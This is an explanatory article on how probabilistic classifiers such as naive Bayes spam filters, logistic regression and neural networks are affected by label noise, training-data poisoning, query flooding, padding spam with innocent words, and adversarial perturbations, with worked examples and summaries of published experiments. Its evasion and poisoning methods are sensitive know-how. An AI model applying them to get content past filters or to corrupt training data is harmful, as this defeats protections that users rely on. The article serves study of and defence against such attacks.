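# How Probabilistic Classifiers Respond to Noisy, Poisoned and Flooded Data

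## What is a probabilistic classifier, and what can be wrong with its data?

A probabilistic classifier is a program that assigns a probability to each label an input could have. A spam filter, for instance, may give a message a 0.97 probability of being spam and a 0.03 probability of being legitimate. Other classifiers tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, look for intrusions in network traffic, or estimate which word comes next in a text. Maron invented naive Bayes, one of the simplest methods, in 1961 to sort documents by subject (Jurafsky and Martin, *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, 2026).

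Such a classifier learns from a training set of labeled inputs, then classifies new inputs, called queries. Many learning methods assume that the training examples and the queries come from the same source. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out that real data often break this assumption even without an attacker, and that an attacker who controls some of the examples or some of the queries can easily break it on purpose. How much that matters depends on the classifier's arithmetic, which is easiest to follow in a filter small enough to work out by hand.

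### A small spam filter

Suppose a filter learns from 1,000 messages, 400 of them spam and 600 legitimate, and suppose the two piles contain 10,000 words each. Training is just counting. Four of the words come out like this:

| Word | Count in spam | Count in legitimate mail | Likelihood ratio, after adding 1 to each count | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 39 | 9 | 40/10 = 4 | +1.39 |
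| winner | 29 | 2 | 30/3 = 10 | +2.30 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 9 | 5/10 = 0.5 | −0.69 |
| invoice | 0 | 19 | 1/20 = 0.05 | −3.00 |

A clue's likelihood ratio is its probability under one label divided by its probability under the other. The word "winner" is ten times as common in this spam as in this legitimate mail, so its likelihood ratio for spam is 10.

Now a query arrives: "free winner Tuesday". Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is spam:

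P(spam | message) = P(message | spam) × P(spam) / P(message)

The same rule holds for "legitimate", with the same P(message) at the bottom. Dividing one equation by the other removes that term and leaves the odds:

P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message) = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × P(message | spam) / P(message | legitimate)

The last fraction is a problem, because the filter has probably never seen this exact message before. Naive Bayes gets round it with an assumption that is plainly false but useful: given the label, each word occurs independently of the others. The probability of the message is then the product of the probabilities of its words. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

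log-odds of spam = ln(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + the sum over all words w of ln(P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate))

The first term is the prior log-odds, the filter's estimate before it counts any words. Each word adds its log-likelihood ratio. For the query above, the sum is −0.41 + 1.39 + 2.30 − 0.69 = 2.59. The filter converts log-odds L to a probability by computing 1/(1 + e^−L), which gives 0.93 here. If the sender adds the word "invoice", the sum falls to −0.41 and the probability to 0.40.

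A system that uses a classifier acts when the probability exceeds a chosen value, called the decision threshold. The filter removes "free winner Tuesday" at a threshold of 0.5 but delivers it at 0.95. On the log-odds scale, these thresholds are 0 and 2.94. Some filters use two thresholds. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes SpamBayes, an open-source filter that uses them to sort mail into spam, legitimate and "unsure".

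Errors in the data can more easily reverse a classifier's decision when the query lies close to the threshold. *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers*, a 2008 textbook section from Cambridge University Press, describes a classifier that picks out news stories about interest rates. The text "rate discount dlrs world" scores 0.67 + 0.46 − 0.71 − 0.35 = 0.07, just above the threshold of zero, while "prime dlrs" scores −0.01, just below it. A very small change in any of the weights would reverse either decision, but it would take a large change to reverse the decision on a message with a log-odds score of 10.

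### Why the filter adds one to every count

The word "invoice" never occurs in the spam pile, so its raw frequency there is zero. Because the classifier multiplies word frequencies, it would treat any message containing "invoice" as certainly legitimate, however many times the message also contains "winner". Jurafsky and Martin give an example with five miniature film reviews as training data and the query "predictable with no fun". No negative review contains "fun", and no positive one contains "predictable" or "no", so without a correction both labels get a probability of zero and the classifier cannot choose between them. (It ignores "with", which occurs in none of the reviews.) With Laplace smoothing, which adds one to every word count under each label, the classifier labels the review negative by odds of nearly two to one.

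Smoothing also limits the effect of a single bad example. Suppose one new spam message contains "invoice". Without smoothing, the word's weight would jump from minus infinity to −2.94. With smoothing, it moves from −3.00 to −2.30. That is still a large change compared with adding one more "free" to the spam pile, which shifts the weight of "free" by about 0.02. An extra example affects a rare word more than a common one because the rare word has fewer examples already.

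### Are the probabilities true?

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a spam filter is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the messages it scores 0.9 are spam. Naive Bayes is often badly calibrated because of its independence assumption. If "prize" appears in exactly the messages that contain "winner", the second word carries no new information, but the filter still adds 2.30 to the log-odds for it, multiplying the odds by 100 when the evidence justifies only 10. The label may well be right, since the classifier only has to land on the correct side of the threshold, but the stated probability is too high.

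### Other ways from a score to a probability

Logistic regression also adds a starting value and a weight for each clue. The sum can be any number, so the model can treat it as log-odds, which range from minus infinity to plus infinity, as Çöltekin (2025) notes in lecture slides from the University of Tübingen, and convert it to a probability between 0 and 1. Naive Bayes finds its weights by counting each word separately, while logistic regression adjusts all the weights together until the probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible. If "winner" and "prize" always occur together, their combined weight reflects the evidence of one word rather than two.

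A neural network puts several layers of calculation before that last step. These layers turn the raw input into features learned during training, and the final layer computes one score for each label. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are positive and add up to 1. With two labels, this is the logistic formula again, applied to the difference between the scores. The network has no fixed weight for each word, because a word's effect depends on everything around it.

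A language model is also a classifier. Jurafsky and Martin note that each word can be treated as a class, so predicting the next word means classifying the text so far. In practice the labels are many thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The correct label at each position in the training text is the token that comes next, so nobody labels the text by hand. Anyone whose writing ends up in the training set therefore supplies the labels as well as the inputs.

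### Noise, poisoning and flooding

Training data often go wrong for ordinary reasons. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error, ambiguous cases, faulty annotation pipelines and failing sensors. A correctly labeled example can also mislead a classifier if it looks like a typical member of the other class. *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers* uses the term "noise document" for a training document that does not fit the dominant class around it, and warns that such documents are usually hard to identify.

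Diochnos separates noise from poisoning by how the examples to corrupt are selected. Under noise, the selection is random, and each incoming example is open to corruption with probability η. Random classification noise then flips the label. Malicious classification noise lets an adversary choose the label, and in the harshest version the adversary may replace the whole example. A noise model can therefore include an adversary, but the adversary can't choose which examples are open to corruption. A poisoner chooses which examples to alter or add, up to a limit fixed in advance. The older literature sometimes treats poisoning as an extreme case of noise.

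In the small filter, a poisoner's chosen changes can move a score much more than the same number of random ones. The filter gave the message "free winner Tuesday invoice" a score of 0.40. If 5% of the 1,000 training labels flip at random, the expected counts shift a little for every word, some towards spam and some away from it, and the score rises to about 0.46. If a poisoner instead alters 50 messages by inserting "invoice" into 50 of the spam messages, the likelihood ratio of that word goes from 1/20 to 51/20, and the score rises to 0.97.

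Flooding means sending a system so many queries, reports or documents that their number sways it, even if none of them is false. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who puts a victim's address in the sender line of a large spam campaign. The victim then receives a mass of bounce messages, holiday replies and angry complaints. These are not spam, so a filter is right to let them through, but the victim can no longer find the legitimate mail among them. Flooding can also overload the computers running the system, for instance when a filter has to run slow image analysis on thousands of pictures.

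Flooding can turn into poisoning if the system learns from its own queries. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) describes a standard arrangement in which the classifier adds the inputs it has judged to its training set when it retrains. An attacker then needs no access to the training data and can send mail and wait for the classifier to retrain. However, if people label the new examples carefully by hand, the attacker controls the content of the messages but not their labels.

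### Three axes of attack

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks along three axes. The first is influence. A "causative" attack changes what the classifier learns, while an "exploratory" attack leaves the training alone and works only through queries. The second is the kind of harm, which is either missed detections of hostile input or a denial of service, usually caused by false alarms that block legitimate input. Their spam examples cover the four combinations of influence and harm as follows.

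| | Missed detections | False alarms or denial of service |
|---|---|---|
| Through training | Harmless messages carry the words of a coming spam campaign, so that the retrained filter lets the campaign through | Spam carries many ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
| Through queries only | A spammer disguises the wording of a message | A forged sender address brings a flood of replies to the victim's inbox |

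They illustrate the top left cell with a toy example. "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" is a sales pitch, and "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" is closer to a warning. Both use the same nine distinct words, so a filter that looks only at which words are present cannot tell them apart. If it learns to treat the warning as legitimate, it will treat the pitch as legitimate too.

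The third axis is specificity. A targeted attack aims at one particular input, such as a competitor's offer to a customer, and an indiscriminate attack aims at errors over a broad class of inputs. Barreno and colleagues treat this as a spectrum, and attacks in any of the four cells above can fall at either end. An indiscriminate attack shows up in the overall error rate, but a targeted one may leave that rate almost unchanged, so someone who checks only the overall rate can miss it. Huang and colleagues later added another kind of harm, in which private information leaks from the training data.

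### How much of the data is bad?

Contamination can be measured in at least three ways, including the share of examples that are bad, which is the most common measure, and the number of bad examples. These measures can look very different for the same attack. A hundred poisoned examples make up 10% of a training set of 1,000 but one millionth of a training set of 100 million. A learner that can withstand 1% bad examples could withstand a million of them in the larger set, but that tolerance is of little use if a hundred well-chosen examples are enough to do the damage.

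The third measure is the share of the total weight, or how much of the evidence the learner uses comes from the attacker. The poisoner of the small filter altered 5% of the messages. The 50 inserted words were only about 0.25% of the words in the training set, but they were 72% of the occurrences of "invoice", which mostly determine that word's weight. Long messages can have a similar effect. If an attacker adds ten messages of 2,000 words each to the same 1,000 messages, they contribute 1% of the messages and half of the words.

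Something like this explains the result Barreno reports for SpamBayes, where an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable. One version of the attack messages drew on a dictionary of 90,000 words. For other systems, the number of examples is hardly a natural unit. Huang and colleagues also attacked a detector that learns the normal pattern of traffic in a large computer network. They measured the poison by the relative volume of junk traffic, because the detector learns from how the volume on each link varies.

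## When does misleading content in a query change the answer?

A well-trained classifier can still give a wrong answer if the query is misleading. For example, a spammer may pad an advertisement with innocent words, dirt on a lens may add specks to a photograph, or someone may plant a document where a language model will retrieve it. These change the input but not the model's weights. Huang and colleagues observe that most of the attacks spammers are known for work this way, either by disguising words typical of spam or by adding words that are not typical of it.

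### Ten spam words against a few innocent ones

Suppose a filter starts from even odds and a message contains ten words that are each three times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Each word adds ln 3 = 1.10 to the log-odds, for a total of 10.99. The sender then adds words that are each 20 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, and each one subtracts 3.00.

| Innocent words added | Log-odds of spam | Probability of spam |
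|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.99 | 0.99998 |
| 1 | 7.99 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 4.99 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0.27 |

One innocent word, which could easily get into a message by accident, does not change the decision. Three get the message past a threshold of 0.9, and four get it past a threshold of 0.5. This is hard to predict from the first small drop in probability. Each added word lowers the log-odds by 3.00, but the first lowers the probability by 0.0003 and the fourth by 0.61.

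The sender also benefits from leaving out or misspelling spam words. Many filters score only the words that are present, so these words contribute nothing and the score moves back towards the prior. If five of the ten spam words disappear, the log-odds fall to 5.49 and the probability is still 0.996, but adding two innocent words then lowers it to 0.38.

Other versions of naive Bayes also treat the absence of a word as evidence. If a word occurs in 90% of spam and 30% of legitimate mail, its presence has a likelihood ratio of 3 and its absence has a ratio of 0.10/0.70, or 1/7. Hiding the word changes its contribution to the log-odds from +1.10 to −1.95, a swing of about 3, which helps the sender as much as adding an innocent word. A filter should therefore distinguish "absent" from "unknown". If a mail server has stripped the headers, naive Bayes can leave the header terms out of the sum.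 A neural network usually needs a number in every input position, so somebody has to fill in the missing values, and the network processes them as if they were real.

### Why random errors cancel and chosen ones add

In a linear score with d features, all with weight w, an error might move each feature up or down by a fixed amount δ. If an adversary picks the directions, every change pushes the score the same way and the total shift is dwδ. If the directions are random and independent, most of the changes cancel, and the shift has mean zero and standard deviation √d × wδ. The aligned shift is therefore √d times the typical random one, or 100 times for d = 10,000.

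With weights of size w = 1, d = 10,000 features and a score 10 above the threshold, an adversary needs to move each feature by just over 0.001 to change the decision. Random changes of that size typically shift the score by 0.1, so they would have to be about 100 times larger for a typical shift to be large enough to change the decision.

For any linear score, even one with unequal weights, the worst perturbation of a given length points along the weight vector. A random perturbation of the same length is nearly at right angles to that vector when the number of features, d, is large, so it usually changes the score much less. In a linear example with 2,500 features from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), the classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change that fools it. The multiple is below √2,500 = 50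 because noise counts as tolerated only if it changes the label at most 1% of the time, which is a stricter test than whether a typical perturbation changes it.

An adversary can change a classifier's answer while controlling only some directions in the input space. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an adversary who chooses the worst change within a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space. To change a linear classifier's answer, this adversary needs a change about √(d/m) times as large as an unrestricted adversary would need. When m is 1% of d, the factor is 10, and the paper notes that a change of that size might still be imperceptible in complex images.

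For errors to cancel, they must also be independent and average zero. A faulty camera that darkens every pixel shifts them all in the same direction. If most of the weights have the same sign, this can change the classifier's score as much as a deliberate attack. Random words can also shift the score on average, as tests on spam filters showed.

### What happened when people padded spam

In the early 2000s, opinion on whether spammers could defeat Bayesian filters by adding innocent words followed commercial interest. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) pointed out that two companies selling other kinds of filter claimed this worked, and makers of Bayesian filters denied it. Paul Graham, an early advocate of Bayesian filtering, had argued in 2002 that the most innocent words are the names of the recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's work, which a spammer can't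 know.

Graham-Cumming tested whether added words could get spam past POPFile, an open-source Bayesian filter. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the copies got through. He had more success with feedback. After sending 10,000 messages to one user and recording which ones arrived, he could identify a small set of words that got the message past the filter.

In 2004 Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, using 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections. They took one short spam message that both filters caught, added between 10 and 400 words, and repeated this 1,000 times for each number of words. In one version the words came from a dictionary and in the other from a list of common English words, with the spam-like ones removed. CRM114 caught every copy. SpamBayes labeled them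 as follows:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Graham-Cumming says that only 50 common words are needed to get a message past SpamBayes, but that counts "unsure" as a success. With 50 words, SpamBayes labeled none of the copies legitimate. Adding the original message to the training data helped the filter a little. With 100 common words, the number of copies labeled legitimate fell from 943 to 735, but with 200 words, all 1,000 were still labeled legitimate.

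The result puzzled people on the SpamBayes developers' mailing list. A correspondent quoted by Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, expected common words to score between 0.4 and 0.6, a range that SpamBayes mostly ignores. When Meyer reran the experiment with public mail as training data, the result at 50 words was even worse, with 319 of 1,000 copies passing as legitimate. When he trained on his own mail, none passed at any length, although up to 903 were "unsure".

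Part of the difference comes from the starting score. Before any padding, the same message scored 0.93 in the filter trained on public mail and 0.998 in the one trained on Meyer's own. The message also had almost no headers, which many Bayesian filters use heavily, so the padding had less evidence to outweigh than in normal mail. The experiment shows that padding can work, but 100 words is not a reliable estimate of how much a spammer would need.

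### Random, common and well-chosen words

In a larger 2005 study, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled, and tested them on 10,000 later ones. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labeling mistakes. They then rescaled the weights so that adding words with a total weight of −1 would be just enough to get the median blocked spam message through, which let them calculate how many words a sender would need. The table gives the result for the most helpful source of words in each case.

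| How the sender picks the words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Common in ordinary English | 898 | 845 |
| Much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112 | 149 |
| By sending the filter a few thousand test messages | 59 | 20 |
| By sending it over 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words to a message made it look more like spam. Most email was spam by then, and so many spammers had already added random words that the average dictionary word had become evidence of spam. Deliberately chosen words were far better at getting spam past the filter, and feedback from the filter reduced the number needed to a few dozen or fewer. This fits the pattern that random errors tend to cancel while aligned errors add up, except that the random words didn't cancel out here, and their average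 effect happened to help the filter.

Logistic regression was more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to fool for a sender who could test it. It missed 31% less spam when nobody was attacking, partly because it gave some words very large weights. Its most negative weight was −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes. In principle, two such words could get the median message past logistic regression, while naive Bayes would need at least eight. When Lowd and Meek trained a version of logistic regression with smaller weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words. This version was still easier to fool than naive Bayes, and they expected that shrinking the weights further would reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

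Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. Padding messages with the best words made naive Bayes block 87% less spam and logistic regression more than 99% less. After retraining on padded messages, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the padding. However, the test and retraining messages drew on the same word lists, so the experiment doesn't show how the filters would perform if a spammer switched to new words.

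### Counting the same evidence twice

Naive Bayes makes padding more effective than it should be because it treats related clues as separate evidence. Suppose the four innocent words in the worked example belong to a standard footer, so that any message with one of them has all four. The footer is a single clue with a likelihood ratio of 1/20, and the correct probability of spam is 0.9997. Naive Bayes subtracts 3.00 from the log odds four times instead of once and gives 0.27.

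Double counting can also work against the sender. If the ten spam words always came in pairs, they would be worth only 5.49 in log-odds, but the filter would still count 10.99. However, the sender chooses the padding and can pick words that usually appear together, which the filter also overcounts.

Repeating a single word is the extreme case. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006), a spam message that POPFile had scored 0.9998 passed as legitimate after 1,000 extra copies of the common word "one" were added. The word is nearly neutral, with a probability of 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam, but POPFile counted each copy as new evidence.

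The published figures are enough to check this. Each copy of the word "one" lowers the log-odds of spam by ln(0.536/0.464), or about 0.143, so 1,000 copies lower them by about 143. The message started at 8.67 and should have ended at about −134, which matches the article's final probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵⁹. Only 61 copies would have been needed to bring the probability below 0.5.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming estimate that the trick would work between 50% and 80% of the time. They base this on the share of common words that leaned towards legitimate mail in several users' filters, not on a trial with many messages. Repeating a word has no effect on filters such as SpamBayes, which count each word once per message, but padding a message with many different words can still affect them.

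Logistic regression avoids much of the double counting but is still vulnerable. In Lowd and Meek's results, a sender who could test the filter needed only nine words against logistic regression, compared with 29 against naive Bayes.

### Caps and an "unsure" label

Large weights and repeated words reduce the number of different words a sender must add, so a filter can limit both. Suppose the filter in the worked example keeps every likelihood ratio between 1/5 and 5. The ten spam words are unaffected, but each innocent word now subtracts only 1.61 from the log-odds. The sender needs six innocent words instead of three to get below 0.9, and seven instead of four to get below 0.5. In general, if no word can move the log-odds by more than c, and each word counts only once, k added words can't move the log-odds by more than kc.

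A cap makes the filter less accurate on legitimate mail. For example, a legitimate message might contain one strong innocent word (ratio 1/20) and two mildly spam-like words (ratio 3 each). Without the cap, its probability of being spam is 9/29, or 0.31. With the cap, the probability rises to 9/14, or 0.64, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming suggest limiting how many times a word can count in one message, or ignoring words close to neutral. If POPFile had counted at most ten copies of "one", the padding would have lowered the log-odds by 1.4 instead of 143. Ignoring near-neutral words would have stopped that attack, but it doesn't protect against padding with strongly innocent words.

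An "unsure" label changes how the filter handles messages with middling scores, but not the scores themselves. If the filter labels everything between 0.2 and 0.9 "unsure", the message with three or four innocent words goes into a separate folder. A fifth innocent word lowers the probability to 0.02, and the message reaches the inbox. In Wittel and Wu's experiment, the label made a large difference at 50 common words, when 984 of 1,000 copies were "unsure", but none at 200, when all were labeled legitimate. Someone also has to read the "unsure" folder, so a sender who can fill it with spam still wastes the user's time.

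### Classification as a game

Spammers can keep padding messages, and filters can keep being retrained in response, indefinitely. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game. The spammer gains something for each spam message that gets through and loses something for each change. The filter gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, and it loses much more by blocking legitimate mail than by letting spam through. The spammer's best move is to find the changes that get a message below the threshold with the smallest total loss, and to make them only if that loss is smaller than the gain from delivery.

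A filter that knows this can work backwards. For each message x′ that arrives, it asks which original spam messages x the spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. Ordinary naive Bayes delivers a message with ten spam words and just enough strong innocent words to bring it below the threshold. The game-playing filter gives the same message a much higher probability of being spam, because a spammer who stops padding as early as possible would send such a message.

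Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost 1 point for each word added, so it could add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. The figures below are for the setting in which the filter's penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times its penalty for missing a spam message.

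| Spam messages missed, out of 481 | Ordinary naive Bayes | Game-playing filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | – |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| Up to 20 words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The game-playing filter almost completely undid the effect of the added words without blocking any legitimate messages. But the test favored the filter. The simulated spammer behaved exactly as the filter's design assumed, knew every weight in the original filter, and did not know that the filter had adapted. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic and said it remained to be seen whether the method would work against imperfect but persistent spammers.

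When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue for many rounds, it never stabilized. Spammers used the best innocent words until the filter learned to associate them with spam. Once the spammers stopped using those words, the words became innocent again, and the spammers went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, but it outperformed ordinary naive Bayes in every round.

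### Random and worst-case noise in neural networks

For very small changes to its input, a neural network behaves much like a linear score whose weights are given by the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each input value. An adversary who can calculate or estimate the gradient can choose thousands of tiny input changes that all push the output in the same direction.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that this works on a broad class of convolutional networks, a common design for images, when their weights are random. With probability at least 0.95, one step along the gradient is enough to reverse the network's output, because the output is usually of moderate size and the gradient is not too small and hardly changes over a short distance. For typical inputs, the step is about 1/√d of the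 input's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network, where d is the number of input values. For 10,000 input values, 1/√d is 1%. The theorem covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers, so it shows that the weakness can exist without training, but not how large it is in networks people use.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of random noise and deliberate attacks on 229 trained networks. The table shows results for one of them, an 18-layer network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. The noise is uniform, and the radius is a limit on its size.

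| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Correct answers kept, random noise of radius 0.03 | Correct answers kept, random noise of radius 0.12 | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| On randomly perturbed images | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.05% |
| On worst-case images | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 49.46% |

The noise columns include only images that the network initially classified correctly, while the attack column includes all images, but this difference hardly matters when the attack figure is zero. The ordinarily trained network was nearly unaffected by mild random noise but had no resistance to a deliberate attack. Training with random noise improved the noise figures but did almost nothing against the attack. Stronger random noise also did serious damage.

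*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) reports a similar gap. An ordinary network's accuracy was 59% under Gaussian noise and 0% under two strong attacks. The sizes of the noise and the attacks are not comparable, so these figures don't measure how much more harmful an attack is. Adding correlated random variation inside the network raised accuracy to 82% under the noise and to 33–35% under the attacks.

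Measured robustness to random noise also depends on the kind of noise the tester picks. At a radius of 0.12, Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network kept 47% of its correct answers under uniform noise but only about 30% under Gaussian or Laplace noise, which occasionally change the input much more. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) objects that such tests assume a known noise distribution, which people rarely have in practice. Testing with the wrong distribution can make a classifier look safer than it is, even when nobody is trying to fool the classifier.

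## Why do random label errors mostly average out?

Wrong labels in the training data can also cancel out if they are random. In the small spam filter, flipping 5% of the labels at random moved one message's score only from 0.40 to 0.46. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) worked out when a learner can rely on this. Its example is a new customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller. The official occasionally overlooks a smuggler's stash, or finds contraband that someone hid in an innocent traveller's luggage.

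In the random classification noise model, the inputs are genuine and each label flips with probability η, independently of the input and of every other label. The noise rate η must be below 1/2, because at 1/2 each label is a coin toss and contains no information.

A learner with clean labels can reject any classifier that contradicts even one training example. When labels are noisy, that rule may eliminate every candidate, including the correct one, so Angluin and Laird's learner picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels.

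### Measured error and true error

Call the share of noisy labels that a classifier disagrees with its measured error, and the share of inputs it really gets wrong its true error. A classifier can disagree with a noisy label in two ways:

- It is wrong and the label is right. This has probability (1−η) × true error.
- It is right and the label is wrong. This has probability η × (1 − true error).

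Adding the two and collecting terms gives the expected measured error:

measured error = η + (1−2η) × true error

Suppose η is 0.2 and two spam filters have true errors of 5% and 10%. The expected counts for 1,000 messages are:

| | Filter with 5% true error | Filter with 10% true error |
|---|---|---|
| Filter wrong, label right | 40 | 80 |
| Filter right, label wrong | 190 | 180 |
| Total disagreements | 230 | 260 |

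The filters have measured errors of 23% and 26%. Both are far higher than the true errors, but the better filter still has the lower one. The noise multiplies every classifier's true error by 0.6 and adds 20 points, so the gap of 5 points becomes 3. Diochnos points out that the ranking stays the same even if none of the candidates is perfect. At η = 0.6 the multiplier would be −0.2, and the worse filter would look better.

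### How many examples are enough?

The identity describes expected values, and a small sample can stray from them. With 100 messages, chance typically shifts a measured error of 23% by about 4 points, which is more than the gap between the two filters. With 10,000 messages, the typical shift is about 0.4 points.

Angluin and Laird give a number of examples that is always sufficient when the learner chooses from a finite list of candidates that includes the correct classifier:

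m ≥ 2 · e⁻² · (1−2η)⁻² · ln(2|H|/δ)

Here m is the number of training examples, e is the limit that the chosen classifier's true error must stay below, |H| is the number of candidate classifiers, and δ is the probability of failure that the learner will accept. A customs official who wants to be 98% sure of learning a rule that is right at least 80% of the time would set e to 0.2 and δ to 0.02. If the learner knows only an upper bound on η, that bound replaces η in the formula.

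The proof uses the gap in expected measured error between the correct classifier, at η, and bad candidates, those with a true error of e or more, at η + (1−2η)e or higher. If every candidate's measured error is within (1−2η)e/2 of its expected value, no bad candidate can have a lower measured error than the correct classifier. With η = 0.2 and e = 0.05, the expected measured error is 20% for the correct classifier and at least 23% for bad candidates, so each measured error must be within 1.5 percentage points of its expected value to guarantee this.

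By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an error measured on m independent examples misses its expected value by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2mt²). Setting t to half the gap gives 2·exp(−m·e²(1−2η)²/2) for one candidate. The probability that at least one of the |H| candidates misses by that much is at most |H| times this. Requiring that product to be at most δ gives the bound on m.

The table applies the formula to a million candidates, a target error of 5% and a 1% chance of failure.

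| Noise rate η | What remains of a 5-point gap | (1−2η)⁻² | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 1 | 15,300 |
| 0.2 | 3 points | 2.8 | 42,500 |
| 0.4 | 1 point | 25 | 382,000 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 points | 100 | 1,530,000 |

Noise therefore adds few examples to the number needed at moderate rates, but very many when the rate is close to 1/2. The factor is squared because chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, so a gap one fifth as wide takes 25 times as many examples to detect.

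The number of candidates matters much less, because it appears inside a logarithm. With a trillion candidates instead of a million, the learner needs only 72% more examples. Many classifiers have weights that can take any value, which makes the list of candidates infinite. The logarithm is then replaced by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. For a linear filter with 1,000 word weights and a threshold, the VC dimension is 1,001. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples grows in proportion to the product of the VC dimension, 1/e and (1−2η)⁻². Laird had already replaced 1/e² with 1/e for finite lists, so the numbers in the table are larger than necessary.

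### Estimating the noise rate from noisy data

The formula needs an upper bound on η, which people who collect data rarely know but can get from the same noisy source. A perfect classifier disagrees with the labels only where the labels are wrong, so its measured error is close to η, and every other candidate's expected measured error is higher. The lowest measured error among the candidates therefore estimates the noise rate.

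The closer η is to 1/2, the more precise the estimate has to be, but nobody knows in advance how close it is. Angluin and Laird's procedure therefore tries the bounds 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to 1/2 and drawing a larger sample each time. It stops when the lowest measured error is below the current bound by a safety margin, which starts at 1/8 and halves each round.

For η = 0.2, the lowest measured error is near 0.20. This is above 1/4 − 1/8 = 0.125, so the procedure rejects 1/4. In the second round, 0.20 is well below 3/8 − 1/16 = 0.3125, so it accepts 3/8. With the sample sizes in Diochnos's version, a million candidates and a 1% chance of failure, the two rounds use about 3,300 examples. Using 3/8 instead of 0.2 in the main formula adds more examples than that, because it raises the noise factor from 2.8 to 16.

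The estimate depends on one of the candidates being perfect. Otherwise, a lowest measured error of 23% could mean 23% noise and a perfect classifier, 20% noise and a best classifier with 5% true error, or clean labels and a best classifier that is wrong 23% of the time. The noisy labels alone can't distinguish these cases. An imperfect best classifier makes the noise estimate too high, which is the safe direction for an upper bound.

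### When some labels are noisier than others

People mislabel some inputs more often than others. They might mislabel 40% of newsletters, which some recipients want and others don't, but only 1% of obvious scams. The Massart noise model allows for this by giving each input x its own flip probability η(x), which the learner doesn't know but which never exceeds a fixed bound below 1/2.

A mistake on input x now adds 1−2η(x) times the probability of that input to the expected measured error. This amount is always positive, so the correct classifier still has the lowest expected measured error. A classifier with a true error of e or more has an expected measured error at least (1−2η)e higher, where η is now the upper bound on η(x). This gap is at least as large as before, so the same number of examples is enough.

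However, label noise can change the ranking of imperfect classifiers. Suppose one filter misclassifies 5% of messages, all with clean labels, and another misclassifies 10%, all newsletters, 40% of which are mislabeled. These mistakes add 5 percentage points to the first filter's measured error but only 2 to the second's, so the second looks better although it makes twice as many mistakes. If no perfect filter is available, a learner that minimizes disagreements with the labels will choose the worse filter, however much data it has.

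### An adversary at randomly chosen positions

Under malicious classification noise, a coin toss determines whether an adversary may corrupt each label. The adversary then chooses whether to flip the labels it may corrupt, and can take all the earlier examples into account. Diochnos presents a theorem by Sloan that the same number of examples is enough as for random noise, again provided the correct classifier is among the candidates.

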